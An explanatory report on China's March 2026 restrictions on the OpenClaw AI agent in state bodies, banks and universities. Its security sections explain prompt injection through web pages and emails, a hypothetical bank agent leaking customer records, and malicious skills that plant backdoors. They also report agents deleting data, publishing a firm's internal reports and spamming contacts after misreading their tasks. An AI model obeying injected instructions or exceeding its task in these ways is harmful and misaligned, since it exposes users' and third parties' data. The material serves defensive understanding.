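# China's March 2026 restrictions on the OpenClaw AI agent in government and state enterprises

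## What OpenClaw is and how it spread in China

OpenClaw is a free, open-source AI agent that runs on a person's own computer and uses a language model to carry out tasks there, such as answering email or reorganising files. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025. By early March 2026 it had become a craze in China, where people called it the "lobster" after its logo. That month Chinese government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, told their staff not to install it on office computers. Meanwhile, other government bodies published rules for using it safely, and several local governments offered money to companies building on it. All of these reactions stemmed from the program's broad access to users' computers.

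### From chatbot to agent

China Briefing's *China Agentic AI OpenClaw Boom* (2026) describes the request-response loop that has dominated consumer AI since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, in which the user submits a prompt, the model generates a reply, and nothing more happens until the next prompt. An AI agent runs the same kind of model in a longer loop. Software prompts the model for a plan, carries out the first step with a tool such as a browser, file or email account, gives the model the result as text, and prompts it for the next step, until the job succeeds or fails. Tsinghua University Press' *一人公司超级助手*, a handbook on using OpenClaw to run a "one-person company" in which AI tools do the work of staff, gives the example of tidying the files on a desktop. A chatbot suggests making some folders, while an agent makes the folders and moves the files.

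The language model inside an agent still produces only text, but the software around it runs part of that text as commands. Gordon (2026), in *‘Raise a lobster’*, calls this software an "agentic harness". OpenClaw is a harness without a model, so each user connects one, which may be Claude or GPT from the United States, DeepSeek from China, or a smaller model running on the user's own machine. Two offices that both run OpenClaw may therefore be sending their data to companies in different countries, or to no outside company.

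### The parts of the program

OpenClaw's central component is the gateway, a program that runs continuously in the background. According to *Gateway architecture*, part of the project's documentation, each machine has one gateway, which holds the connections to all the chat services through which users send instructions. By default it listens at 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses to reach itself, so other machines cannot connect unless the owner changes the setting or opens a tunnel. A new device needs approval before it can connect, although the gateway can automatically approve connections from its own machine. The owner can also switch off the password check, a setting the documentation reserves for private networks. Phones can connect too, and may give the agent access to their camera, location and recordings of their screen.

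Users mostly don't deal with any of this. They send instructions through an ordinary chat app, as they would to a colleague. In much of the world the app is WhatsApp or Telegram, and in China it is WeChat, DingTalk or ByteDance's office app Feishu. The gateway passes each instruction to the agent itself, which calls the language model, usually on a remote server, and then acts on the reply.

The agent acts through tools and skills. Tools are general abilities, such as reading and writing files, running terminal commands and operating a browser. A skill is an add-on for a particular job. The simplest kind is a folder containing a text file that describes, in ordinary language, what the skill is for, what inputs it takes and how to run it. Third parties write most skills, and ClawHub, the main marketplace, carries thousands.

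The remaining part, memory, is a set of text files on the disk that the user can open and edit. One file holds the agent's character and tone, and others hold its duties, its permitted tools, a description of its user and the facts it should keep. Since the files survive a restart, the agent can learn a preference in one conversation and apply it weeks later. OpenClaw also has a timer, the "heartbeat", which starts jobs on a schedule. A user can ask once for an evening digest of the day's mail, and the agent then opens the mailbox every day, even when nobody is at the computer.

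### Sorting an inbox, step by step

An office worker might message OpenClaw from Feishu, asking it to file newsletters, draft replies to anything urgent, and report back. The request passes through OpenClaw's parts roughly as follows.

| Step | What happens | What the program needs |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving the order | The gateway picks up the chat message and checks the sender against a list of permitted users | A login to the chat account |
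| Loading context | The agent opens its memory files and the earlier conversation | Permission to read files on the disk |
| Planning | The agent sends the order and the context to the model, which returns a plan and a first command | Network access and a key to the model account |
| Fetching mail | A mail skill downloads the unread messages | A mailbox password or access token |
| Sorting | The text of the messages goes to the model, which returns a folder or a draft reply for each | Permission to pass the mail to whoever runs the model |
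| Acting | The skill moves the newsletters and saves the drafts | Permission to change the mailbox, and to send from it if replies are to go out |
| Reporting | The gateway posts a summary in the chat, and the agent notes any new preference | Permission to write files on the disk |

With a full inbox, the middle steps repeat many times. Most of these permissions are ordinary on their own (any mail program holds a mailbox password), but it is unusual for one program to hold so many at once, and for them to go so far beyond the task. *Case Study* (2026), from Singapore's regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), points out that OpenClaw by default inherits all the privileges of the user account that installed it. An agent told to sort one mailbox can therefore open any file its user can open, including the stored keys and tokens for other services, unless the user has turned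 on a sandbox, a walled-off area in which the program runs. Security engineers follow the opposite rule, least privilege, which gives a program only the permissions its task requires.

The sources disagree about whether the sorting step sends data off the user's machine. The Tsinghua handbook says all data stay on it. According to IMDA, OpenClaw typically relies on an outside model, and the user's messages, along with files and emails the agent can reach, may go to that model's provider automatically, without the user fully realising it. IMDA is right about the usual set-up. The memory files and settings do stay on the local disk, but the contents of the mail stay on the machine only if the model runs there too, and few laptops can run a strong one. The sorting step also mixes the user's order with text written by strangers. This makes prompt injection possible, because the agent can follow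 an instruction hidden in an email as if it came from the user.

### Names and ownership

Steinberger first published the software on 24 November 2025 as Warelay. By early January 2026 it was called Clawdbot, a play on Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic complained about the trademark, so the project became Moltbot on 27 January. Steinberger disliked that name, and three days later it became OpenClaw. It spread quickly among programmers. By 2 March, about 247,000 users of GitHub, the site where developers share code, had starred it, the site's form of bookmarking.

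In mid-February Steinberger took a job at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. He wrote in his announcement that OpenClaw would go to a foundation and "stay open and independent", and that OpenAI already sponsored the project. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed on 15 February that the company would continue to support it (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*). When the Chinese craze began, no company sold OpenClaw as a product, and its licence let anyone copy, alter and resell the code. But its creator and lead developer worked for an American AI company that helped to fund it.

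### The craze of March 2026

China's big cloud providers (Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu and JD.com) all adopted OpenClaw or an offshoot of it within a few weeks, as its licence allowed. On a Friday afternoon in March, nearly 1,000 people queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen to have the company's engineers install the program on their laptops. According to Gordon, they included students, retirees and office workers. A similar queue formed at Baidu's offices in Beijing on 11 March, the day Bloomberg reported the instructions to state employees.

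Free installation appealed to people partly because early versions of OpenClaw required typed commands and a paid account with a model provider. China Briefing estimated that a non-technical person could install it in under an hour with technical guidance. People without such guidance paid engineers 500 yuan (about $72) to come and install it, and paid again to have it removed if they changed their minds.

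The companies responded with versions that users did not have to install manually. According to Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026), Tencent's QClaw offered one-click set-up, and its WorkBuddy put a version on the desktop. The start-up MiniMax released MaxClaw, and another start-up, Moonshot, released Kimi Claw. Alibaba's JVS Claw let smartphone users who could not code use agents. Caixin Global (2026) observed that many of the companies' products ran OpenClaw in the cloud rather than on the user's device, for security. Versions for businesses came a little later. Headlines collected by DoNews, a Chinese technology site, date Baidu's DuMate, which runs in a sandbox on a company's own machines, to 22 March, and Tencent's ClawPro, advertised as taking ten minutes to install, to 2 April.

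Because of these products, "using OpenClaw" can mean different things. Someone who runs the original program on a laptop gives it free access to that laptop. With a cloud version, the user instead gives a Chinese technology company whatever files and accounts the agent needs, and the laptop may hold only a chat window.

Running costs were a problem from the start. Model providers charge by the token, a fragment of text, and an agent uses far more tokens than a chatbot because each task takes many calls to the model. A blogger translated by Global Voices estimated costs of 30 to 80 yuan a month for light use of a cheap Chinese model, tens or hundreds of yuan a day for serious work, and several hundred a day for a top foreign model. A rented cloud server added 50 to 200 yuan a month. These figures come from one annoyed user, but they are consistent with what happened next.

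### How many people used it

The best count of OpenClaw installations comes from SecurityScorecard, an American security company cited by the Council on Foreign Relations. It found 85,000 active instances in China and 48,900 in the United States in mid-March 2026. Companies of this kind generally count what they can detect from the public internet. If SecurityScorecard did so here, it would have missed laptops that kept the gateway's default address, and the true totals would be higher in both countries. The figures may also overstate China's lead somewhat, since a rented cloud server is easier to detect from outside than a laptop at home, and Chinese users were strongly encouraged to rent one. Even allowing generously for these errors, 85,000 is small relative to the amount of coverage OpenClaw received. By comparison, Tencent's chatbot Yuanbao, which Gordon treats as an unsuccessful competitor,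 had 109 million users.

Token counts give only a rough idea of how far OpenClaw spread in China. Li's *China LLM usage tops US for fourth week as OpenClaw drives token surge* reports figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers reach many different models. In the week of 23 to 29 March, Chinese models there processed 9.857 trillion tokens, a third more than the week before, against 3.007 trillion for American ones. Commentators took this as a measure of the OpenClaw craze, and agents probably did drive much of the growth. But the figures are sorted by where the models come from, not where the users are. A programmer in Berlin running OpenClaw on a cheap Chinese model adds to the Chinese total, while a Shenzhen office that buys directly from Alibaba adds nothing. The two national totals also add up to far less than the 22.7 trillion tokens that OpenRouter handled that week,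 so the comparison seems to cover only part of the traffic.

OpenClaw's decline is at least as well documented as its rise. TMTPost's *龙虾之父，困在了龙虾里* ("The father of the lobster, trapped in the lobster", 1 September) reports that worldwide weekly downloads peaked above 1.5 million in mid-March, then fell back to their level before the boom. Worldwide visits to OpenClaw's pages halved from a peak of about 28.8 million to 14.2 million in April. In China, according to TMTPost, the trade in home visits went from installing OpenClaw in February to removing it in April. *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* (Capelouto, 2026), also published on 1 September, reports that the United States now had more OpenClaw instances than China.

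Accounts of the decline mostly attribute it to causes other than the official restrictions. Capelouto largely blames the difficulty of the software and the price of tokens. TMTPost adds that from 4 April Anthropic no longer let Claude subscriptions cover use through OpenClaw, which multiplied the cost for the many people who had run it on Claude. It also says that rival agents had by then copied OpenClaw's best ideas and were easier to install. According to Global Voices, official warnings pushed users towards the Chinese versions, which they thought safer. Interest in agents in general continued, and Alibaba released another, MuleRun, on 20 May.

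### The authorities involved

Most of the bodies relevant here answer to the State Council, China's cabinet. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees the telecoms and software industries. The People's Bank of China, the central bank, has the same rank as a ministry. The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission, or state-assets regulator, acts as the owner of roughly a hundred large central-government companies in fields such as oil, power and telecoms. It does not oversee the big state banks. The finance ministry and a state holding company own most of their shares, and the central bank and a separate financial regulator supervise them. An instruction that reached both an oil company and a bank would therefore normally have come through two separate chains of command, or from an authority above both.

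The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and data, is partly outside this arrangement. It is both a government office and the staff of the Communist Party's cyberspace commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, and this Party connection gives it more influence than an ordinary ministry.

Two technical bodies below these appear repeatedly in the public advice on OpenClaw. CNCERT, the national computer emergency response centre, answers to the CAC, which took it over from the MIIT in 2018. The NVDB, a platform for sharing information on cyber threats and software flaws, belongs to the MIIT. Both publish advice and cannot ban products. Local governments answer to the government one level up, and ministries in Beijing have no direct authority over city or district spending on industry. Shenzhen's Longgang district and the city of Wuxi could therefore offer their subsidies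 for OpenClaw projects without asking the CAC.

They could also point to national policy. In August 2025 the State Council set out AI Plus, a programme to embed AI across the economy and public services, and the five-year plan released in early March 2026 reaffirmed it. The programme aims for intelligent terminals (phones, computers and other devices with AI built in) and AI agents to reach an adoption rate of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The State Council gave no formula for measuring the rate, which leaves officials considerable leeway in claiming progress. Government work is one of the six fields in which it wanted AI adopted.

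## What the March 2026 notices told state employees

Nearly everything known about the notices comes from Bloomberg and Reuters reports published on 11 March 2026. Both relied on anonymous sources, and neither printed the text of a notice. Both agencies reported that state bodies were telling staff to keep OpenClaw off office computers, but their accounts leave considerable doubt about how strict the instructions were.

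### The Bloomberg and Reuters reports

Bloomberg was the first to report the notices, and The Star carried its full report as *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026). According to the report, government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, had received notices in the previous few days warning them against installing OpenClaw on office devices for security reasons. Several recipients had to tell their superiors if they had already installed the program or a related app, so that someone could check the machine and perhaps remove the software.

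Some notices barred staff, including those at state-run banks and some government agencies, from installing OpenClaw on office computers or on personal phones that used the company's network. One person told Bloomberg that this ban extended to the families of military personnel. Other notices only required staff to get approval before using the program.

Bloomberg attributes the general warning to its sources as a group, the stricter bans to some of them, and the claim about military families to only one person. That last claim is also the oddest, because China's armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission, which is separate from the ministries and state enterprises, and a rule for soldiers' relatives would presumably have come through military channels. The claim may well be true, but Reuters did not report it, and NTD's *China’s OpenClaw AI Boom Turns Into a Security Crackdown*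 (2026), which repeats it, credits Bloomberg.

Reuters first relayed the story in a report of a few lines, *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (Parashuraman, 2026), and said it could not immediately verify it. In a longer report with the same date, Reuters cited two sources of its own. One said that regulators had told staff at state-owned enterprises not to deploy OpenClaw, in some cases even on personal devices. The other, from a government agency, said that their workplace had not banned the program outright but had warned staff about the risks and advised them not to install it.

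The second report made it hard to doubt that the notices existed, although the two agencies may have spoken to some of the same people. The official's account is also valuable because it is the only passage in either report that describes a particular workplace, which had no ban.

The Chinese press also provides some support. In *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw*, published the same day by the business outlet Yicai, Liao and Chen (2026) reported that banks' internal networks strictly restrict access to agents such as OpenClaw, according to several banking professionals. Some brokerages, by contrast, had begun to experiment with it for organising data, writing reports and automating research on trading strategies. The bankers did not mention a notice, and the restrictions they described could predate OpenClaw's popularity. If so, the notices may have changed little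 on the banks' own computers and mattered more for staff who had the program on a personal phone or laptop.

### Who sent them

Neither news agency named the sender. Bloomberg referred to "Chinese authorities", and Reuters' source referred to "regulators". Both agencies sent questions to the MIIT and the state-assets regulator, but neither replied immediately. The state-assets regulator is a plausible sender of the instructions to state enterprises, but not of those to the big banks, which it does not oversee.

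Some staff faced a ban, while others had to follow an approval procedure or received only advice. Several authorities may each have written to the bodies they supervise, or someone higher up may have issued a general warning that each workplace turned into its own rule. A single order with uniform terms would explain the differences only if many workplaces ignored those terms.

The CNCERT alert, which China Daily (2026) summarises, was public and addressed to institutions and individuals in general. CNCERT called OpenClaw's default security settings "extremely fragile" and gave advice for people who were going to use the program, which was to tighten network controls, manage the sources of their plugins and keep up with security updates. Neither China Daily's summary nor Liao and Chen's contains any instruction to state employees, or any order to declare what they had installed. Some coverage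 conflates this alert with the instruction to state employees. heise's *AI bot hype in China* reports that CNCERT advised authorities, state-owned enterprises and banks not to install OpenClaw on work devices, and cites both a CNCERT notice on WeChat and Bloomberg's report.

The dates don't fit either, because at least some of the notices must be older than CNCERT's alert, which was issued on the evening of Tuesday 10 March. Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) is time-stamped the equivalent of 2:38 pm in Beijing the next day, and by then, according to Bloomberg's sources, the notices had been arriving for days.

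CNCERT's parent, the CAC, could still have been involved in both the public alert and the private warning to state bodies, since the two would naturally go together. But this is a guess, and no source in either report supports it. The distinction also matters in practice, because a public alert from CNCERT leaves employees free to keep using OpenClaw, while an instruction from their own superiors does not.

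### Whether the notices amounted to a ban

Reporters had only descriptions of the documents. The copy of Bloomberg's story in the Taipei Times (2026) calls them "private memos", and the version in The Star refers to "a private announcement". Neither report mentions a law or regulation that supports the notices, or a penalty for disobeying them. The notices seem to have relied on the ordinary authority of an employer or a supervising body. A state bank can decide what runs on its computers without a statute, and it can discipline a clerk who ignores the rule. That authority plausibly covers a personal phone while it is connected to the bank's network, but it covers a phone at home much less clearly and a relative's phone hardly at all. The widest versions of the ban would therefore have been the hardest to enforce.

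Headlines were often firmer than the articles beneath them. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* opens by saying that the central government "warned" state enterprises and agencies. ThePrint's *China restricts govt use of OpenClaw AI apps over security concerns* (2026) reprints Bloomberg's text in full, but the summary above it applies the ban to employees' personal phones and omits Bloomberg's condition that the phones use the company's network. heise, by contrast, wrote that China had avoided a ban.

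The instructions varied by workplace. Bank and agency staff who could not install OpenClaw at all faced a ban, and the state-enterprise staff whom regulators told not to deploy it probably did too. Other offices asked staff to get approval first, which is not a ban, and Reuters' source in the government agency explicitly rejected that word. For the state sector as a whole, the evidence supports only the term "restrictions".

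Agencies that required staff to ask before using OpenClaw were doing roughly what the MIIT recommended to all businesses. In the same week, the ministry's NVDB platform published safety guidelines for everyone using OpenClaw. The Chinese text, as posted by the news site Huanqiu, tells companies to forbid unapproved OpenClaw terminals on their internal networks.

Some state bodies were meanwhile using OpenClaw. Reuters noted that Futian, a district of Shenzhen, had used it to build an agent for civil servants' work, as the state-owned *Southern Daily* reported on 8 March. A research centre under Shenzhen's health commission had held a training session attended by thousands the week before. Reuters could not establish whether the restrictions would end such projects. They would not necessarily do so, because a district government could still approve and set up its own system while employees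 were barred from installing the program on their own initiative.

### What the universities published

The Bloomberg and Reuters reports do not name any bank, ministry or state enterprise that received a notice, but several universities' notices are public. These are an imperfect guide to what the other institutions told their employees, because universities are neither government agencies nor state-owned enterprises, and some of the universities concerned are private. But most Chinese universities are state institutions, and they were reacting to the same program in the same week.

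Blackwell (2026), in *Multiple Chinese Universities Issue Urgent Bans on OpenClaw AI Agent*, counts more than a dozen that issued notices between 9 and 12 March. Despite the title, the rules he lists range widely:

- Zhuhai College of Science and Technology, a private institution, banned the program from campus, ordered its immediate removal and scanned for violations.
- Wuhan University of Science and Technology barred private installations on campus devices and required prior approval for any use, including research.
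- Anhui Normal University told people not to deploy it unless they had to, and barred it from networked campus devices that handled sensitive data.
- Central China Normal University kept it off office servers.
- Jiangsu Normal University allowed it on isolated virtual machines or in the cloud, provided that the public internet could not reach it.

Blackwell was writing for a recruitment site and gets at least one basic fact wrong, dating OpenClaw's launch to January 2026, two months late. His details deserve some caution, but the overall pattern agrees with other evidence. NTD, citing university notices, reports that Nanjing Institute of Technology was among the campuses that ordered staff and students to uninstall the program from campus systems. A milder notice from Shanghai Jian Qiao University, *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示* ("Notice on the safe use of OpenClaw agent software"), lists eight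 kinds of risk, including unexpected bills from an agent that keeps calling a paid model while its owner is away, but only recommends against installing OpenClaw on one's main work device.

The University of Chinese Academy of Sciences' *关于OpenClaw等开源AI智能体网络安全风险排查* ("Checking for network security risks from OpenClaw and other open-source AI agents") is a checklist for people who already run OpenClaw. Its steps are to make sure the campus network cannot reach the program's gateway, set an access token of at least 32 random characters, run the program from an account with few privileges, replace any exposed keys, and keep secret research data away from it. The checklist does not ban the program. The March bulletin of Peking University's network and information office lists a lecture on OpenClaw and a session for sharing ways to use it.

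In the same month, and under the same national warnings, one university was removing OpenClaw while another was teaching it. If government offices were similarly free to set their own rules, Bloomberg's and Reuters' sources could have given different accounts because each was describing the part of the state they knew.

### After the reports

No authority is known to have confirmed or denied the notices. A series of public warnings followed, none of which referred to the notices.

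The notice most relevant to the banks came from the National Internet Finance Association, an industry body backed by the central bank. MLex's *China industry body warns of security, fraud risks from OpenClaw AI agent* (2026) dates the alert to Sunday 15 March. Its wording grew stronger as it was retold. In the fullest account, *China Internet Finance Body Urges Caution on OpenClaw Use in Financial Sector*, Du (2026) reports that the association told financial institutions to exercise caution. Caixin's *China Internet Finance Body Raises Alarm Over OpenClaw AI* (2026) says it warned them against using the program, and an AI-generated digest on the same page says it urged them to ban it. Du's version suggests that there was still no industry-wide ban in mid-March, but the large state banks could have been under stricter instructions of their own.

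Hong Kong, which has a separate administration, publicly announced its restriction on OpenClaw, while the mainland had issued its own privately. GMT8 Press' *Hong Kong Innovation and Technology Bureau* (2026) reports that on 16 March the city's technology secretary, Sun Dong, told journalists that the government's digital office had reminded all departments not to install OpenClaw on computers connected to government networks. The Chinese University of Hong Kong's notice *Beware of Agentic AI Security Risks* urges users to treat the program's security risks with serious caution.

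The nearest public equivalent on the mainland was a guide that CNCERT published on 22 March with the Cyberspace Security Association of China, for individuals, companies, cloud providers and developers (Cui, 2026, *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*). According to ChainCatcher's *The National Internet Emergency Center and others released the OpenClaw Security Usage*, the guide advises ordinary users not to install OpenClaw on the computers they use for daily office work, and to give it a dedicated device or a virtual machine. This was much the same advice that heise had attributed to CNCERT eleven days earlier, but the guide addressed the public at large.

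China's industrial cybersecurity response team issued the first official warning about OpenClaw on 5 February, in an advisory described by NTD. The main events of March were as follows.

| Date | Event | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 8 March | *Southern Daily* reports on Futian's OpenClaw agent for civil servants | Reuters |
| 9 March | *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, posts a long interview with an IT official who urges caution about AI agents | The Star |
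| 9–12 March | More than a dozen universities issue notices of their own | Blackwell |
| Days before 11 March | Agencies, state enterprises and banks receive the internal notices | The Star |
| 10 March, evening | CNCERT issues its public alert | China Daily |
| 11 March | Bloomberg, then Reuters, report the notices | Reuters |
| 11 March | The central bank calls for "proactive yet prudent" management of AI in finance | Tom's Hardware |
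| Same week | The NVDB publishes its safety guidelines | Tom's Hardware |
| 15 March | The National Internet Finance Association issues its alert | MLex |
| 16 March | Hong Kong's government says it has told departments not to install OpenClaw | GMT8 Press |
| 22 March | CNCERT and the Cyberspace Security Association publish their usage guide | Cui |

### The notices since March

Later accounts treat the restrictions as fact without adding evidence. The Council on Foreign Relations, in its review of the OpenClaw boom after 20 May, wrote that several schools had banned the program and that state-owned enterprises were also under a ban. It then discussed the May 2026 Opinions, in which the CAC, the MIIT and the national planning commission encouraged the safe deployment of AI agents and described nineteen settings for using them. A general policy in favour of agents does not by itself cancel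 an employer's rule about one program on its own computers, and the Council does not suggest that it did, though the Opinions may have given cautious workplaces a reason to relax.

It is unclear whether the notices were still in force in December 2026. Superiors who had restricted OpenClaw by internal memo could have lifted the restriction the same way, without outsiders hearing of it. They could also have left it in place and forgotten about it, given how far interest in the program had fallen by September.

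Nobody has established how many workplaces received a notice, how many employees declared an installation, or whether anyone was punished for keeping one. The most awkward unknown is what counted as OpenClaw. Bloomberg's sources spoke of "related apps", which could include the versions sold by Tencent, Alibaba and other Chinese companies, or mean only add-ons to the original. A rule against installing software on an office computer also does not obviously cover an agent that runs in a Chinese company's cloud and receives instructions through WeChat. An employee could give such an agent the office's files without installing anything.

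## The security case for keeping OpenClaw off state computers

According to Bloomberg's sources, the notices restricted OpenClaw for security reasons, but nobody has reported which specific risks worried the senders. The security authorities described the dangers in more detail that month, in public warnings addressed mostly to users in general. The case for keeping OpenClaw off state computers therefore has to combine the authorities' account of how the program fails with what state offices keep on their computers.

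### The four dangers in CNCERT's alert

In its alert of 10 March, CNCERT first noted OpenClaw's broad permissions, which include access to environment variables, settings where programmers often keep passwords and keys. Xiamen University's Tan Kah Kee College said the program can also access browser cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in to websites. CNCERT warned that the default security settings were so weak that an attacker who found one opening could easily take full control of the system. It then described four dangers.

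Prompt injection works because a language model cannot reliably distinguish its user's instructions from the text it is processing. An attacker can hide an instruction in a web page that an agent opens. If the model follows it, the agent acts with all the permissions the user has granted, so the attacker does not need to break into the computer. In CNCERT's example, the agent leaks the user's system keys. This can be worse than losing a document, because a thief can use a key to enter other services until someone revokes it. According to The Hacker News, a security news site, the company PromptArmor showed in February that link previews in chat apps such as Telegram could send confidential data to an attacker as soon as a manipulated agent replied, without the user clicking anything.

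OpenClaw can cause damage by mistake, without an attacker. If an employee asks the agent to clear out old project files, the model might interpret "old" as anything that nobody has opened this year. The operating system would allow the deletion because the employee has permission to delete those files. CNCERT warned that an agent that misunderstood its user could completely erase emails or core production data.

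Two days after CNCERT's warning, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, which belongs to the MIIT, raised a risk that CNCERT had not mentioned. It warned that an agent could misread an instruction, call an export or publishing function by mistake, and put a factory's internal data on the internet. An office with backups can restore deleted files, but it has no way to recall published data. Olejnik's *When your AI agent publishes internal data* describes a similar incident at a cybersecurity firm. The firm's OpenClaw agent apparently had access to its internal threat reports and to Olejnik's public site, where AI agents post assessments of current events. The agent found relevant internal material, credited the source correctly and published it. Nobody had attacked the agent, and it was carrying out its normal task. Another user's agent sent hundreds of unwanted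 messages once it had access to iMessage, according to The Online Citizen's *China restricts OpenClaw AI on government devices amid security concerns* (2026).

An attacker can upload a malicious skill disguised as a useful add-on, and once an employee installs it, its instructions run with the agent's permissions. CNCERT wrote that such skills could steal keys or leave a backdoor, through which an attacker can keep controlling the machine. Reading a skill's code before installing it helps only partly. The Ministry of Public Security's network security information centre found that some skills on ClawHub fetch what they execute from an outside server while running, so an attacker can change the agent's behaviour after the skill has been approved. *China sounds alarm over AI 'skills' that evade guard rails* (Chang, 2026) reports that CNCERT issued a further warning in June, after the craze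 had faded, about skills that trick users into running cryptocurrency-mining software and expose sensitive data.

The remaining danger CNCERT identifies is unpatched vulnerabilities, which are errors in OpenClaw's own code. Once a flaw is public, attackers can look for machines still running the old version and use the flaw to take over the agent, its stored keys and the accounts it is logged in to, even if the language model makes no mistake. Careless settings can do as much damage. MITRE (2026), an American non-profit research organisation, describes a security researcher who in January found hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces open to the internet. The researcher could read the credentials for connected applications, and needed only to give the agent orders through its chat window to gain full control of the container, the walled-off part of the computer in which it ran.

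The authorities and OpenClaw's makers disagreed about how common such exposure would be. The Public Security centre wrote that the program accepts connections from any address by default, whereas the project's documentation lists a default that accepts connections only from the machine itself. Older versions listened on every network connection, according to Shanghai Jian Qiao University, which probably explains the discrepancy. If so, the centre was describing a real danger for people who had not updated, but not the current default.

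### How an agent leaks what it reads

One researcher cited by The Online Citizen called OpenClaw's combination of private data, untrusted content and outside communication a "lethal trifecta". An attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content that tell the agent to send private data out. This kind of leak requires all three elements, although an agent with no outside connection could still delete files.

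Access to a mailbox alone lets an assistant read private mail, receive messages from anybody and send messages to anybody. It is hard to remove any one of these abilities and keep the assistant useful. This makes the problem different from most software flaws, which a programmer can correct without removing a feature that people want.

Data can also leave an office without any trick or mistake, because a remote model has to receive the files it works on. Shanghai Jian Qiao University points out that the company running the model handles every conversation, tool request and result, so it can see any personal information or password the agent reads. The university adds that a dishonest provider could send back its own commands for the agent to run, though it does not accuse any particular company of doing so.

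Chinese users often reach foreign models through relay services, which pass requests on to a company such as OpenAI. In June, the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence agency, warned about privacy breaches and illicit data trading on such platforms (Jiang, 2026, *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*). An office worker who connected OpenClaw to one would be giving the office's files to two outside companies. Using a Chinese model bought directly would keep the data in the country, but the data would still leave the office unless the office ran the model on its own machines. Those machines would probably have to run a smaller model, and Shanghai Jian Qiao University warns that small and outdated models are especially prone to mistaken actions.

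The same ministry has published a case in which ordinary use of AI leaked secrets. Sina's *某科研机构人员违规使用AI软件导致泄密 国安部最新披露* (2026) ("Researcher's improper use of AI software leaks secrets") retells how a researcher, whom the ministry calls Xiao Li, uploaded core data and experimental results to an AI app for help with a report, leaking secret information about the field. The ministry did not name the app, and nothing suggests that it was OpenClaw. Xiao Li had to choose the files and upload them, whereas an agent with access to the whole disk can select files itself, and the user may never learn which ones it opened.

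### A bank clerk and a web page

Suppose a clerk at a state bank has OpenClaw on a laptop and asks it to summarise a web page about mortgage rates. The laptop also holds a spreadsheet of customers' names, account numbers and balances, which the clerk does not mention and the task does not require.

The agent downloads the page and sends its text to the model together with the clerk's request. Usually the clerk just gets a summary. But if someone has hidden an instruction in the page to look for financial records, the model may treat it as part of the clerk's request. If it does, it returns a command to search the disk, and the agent runs the command with the clerk's permissions, which include access to the spreadsheet. The agent then sends the spreadsheet's contents to the model. If the model runs on an outside server, customer data have now left the bank, even if the attacker never receives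 them. One more command can send the data to an address the attacker controls.

The clerk may still receive a good summary and not notice the leak. The bank's security staff may not notice it either, since their records could show only that the clerk's account opened a file and contacted a website, both of which are routine. The bank could have stopped the leak by keeping customer files off the laptop or blocking connections to unknown addresses. It could also have set the agent to ask before opening a file or sending anything, but this works only if the clerk keeps reading the requests carefully after seeing dozens of them.

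Bankers told Liao and Chen that internal bank networks already restrict agents like OpenClaw, so the example does not mean that customer data across China's banks was exposed to it in March 2026. The accident is more plausible on a clerk's own laptop or phone with some work files on it.

### What a state office has to lose

When an agent is hijacked at home, the damage usually falls on the person who installed it. Liao and Chen relay a developer's story about a friend who left a browser open to the internet while using OpenClaw to write code. A few days later, fraudulent charges had almost used up the limit on the friend's credit card. In a bank or a tax office, one employee's account may give access to the records of thousands of people, none of whom chose to use OpenClaw. CNCERT drew a similar contrast, listing photos, chat records and payment accounts among the possible losses for individuals,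 while warning that finance and energy could lose business data, trade secrets and code, and that entire business systems could be brought to a standstill.

The NVDB named attacks through add-ons and the spread of an intrusion across the internal network as the main dangers of using OpenClaw in offices. An attacker who controls one clerk's agent is already behind the organisation's outer defences and can try to reach the databases and management systems that the clerk's machine can contact. The industrial security centre added that an attacker could use the agent to search for other vulnerable machines, because it can run scripts and use the network.

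Some state enterprises would risk physical damage or financial loss as well as their data. The industrial centre warned that if a company installed OpenClaw on the computers operators use to run a plant, the agent could ignore their legitimate instructions and issue wrong ones, which might stop a production line, damage equipment or cause an accident. In finance, the NVDB said, false information planted in the agent's memory could lead to wrong trades, and an agent with no built-in way to stop it could keep placing orders. Neither body gave a case in which these scenarios had occurred. In its manual of 17 March, summarised in MLex's *China warns users of risks from 'OpenClaw' AI agent, urges tighter controls* (2026), the Ministry of State Security cautioned that hijacked agents could also spread misinformation or help with fraud. A false message would presumably be more convincing if it came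 from a real government account.

Sensitive material that is not secret, such as draft policies, personnel files and tender documents, is probably a stronger reason for caution than state secrets, because offices keep it on connected computers. Chinese rules already require offices to keep secret documents on approved machines without an ordinary internet connection. OpenClaw with a remote model would not work on such a machine, so a rule against installing it there would add little. Secrets are still at risk if they end up where they should not be, as they did when Xiao Li uploaded them, and an agent finds them while searching an ordinary computer.

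### The legal duties

Chinese law gives state offices duties that private users do not have. The most relevant come from the laws on state secrets and data security and the rules on critical information infrastructure, meaning systems in fields such as finance, energy and government whose failure could seriously harm the country.

| Rules | Relevant duty | How an agent could cause a breach |
|---|---|---|
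| Law on Guarding State Secrets (revised 2024) | Nobody may store or process state secrets on computers not meant for them, or send secrets over the internet without the prescribed protection | The agent finds a secret document on an ordinary office computer and passes its text to a remote model |
| Data Security Law (2021) | Agencies must keep the personal information and trade secrets they obtain confidential, and need strict approval before they have outsiders store or process government data | The agent sends government files to a model provider that nobody has approved |
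| Critical infrastructure regulations (2021) and Cybersecurity Law | Operators must give priority to secure and trustworthy products, and generally need a security assessment before they send personal information or important data abroad | Staff install a program that nobody has vetted and connect it to a foreign model |

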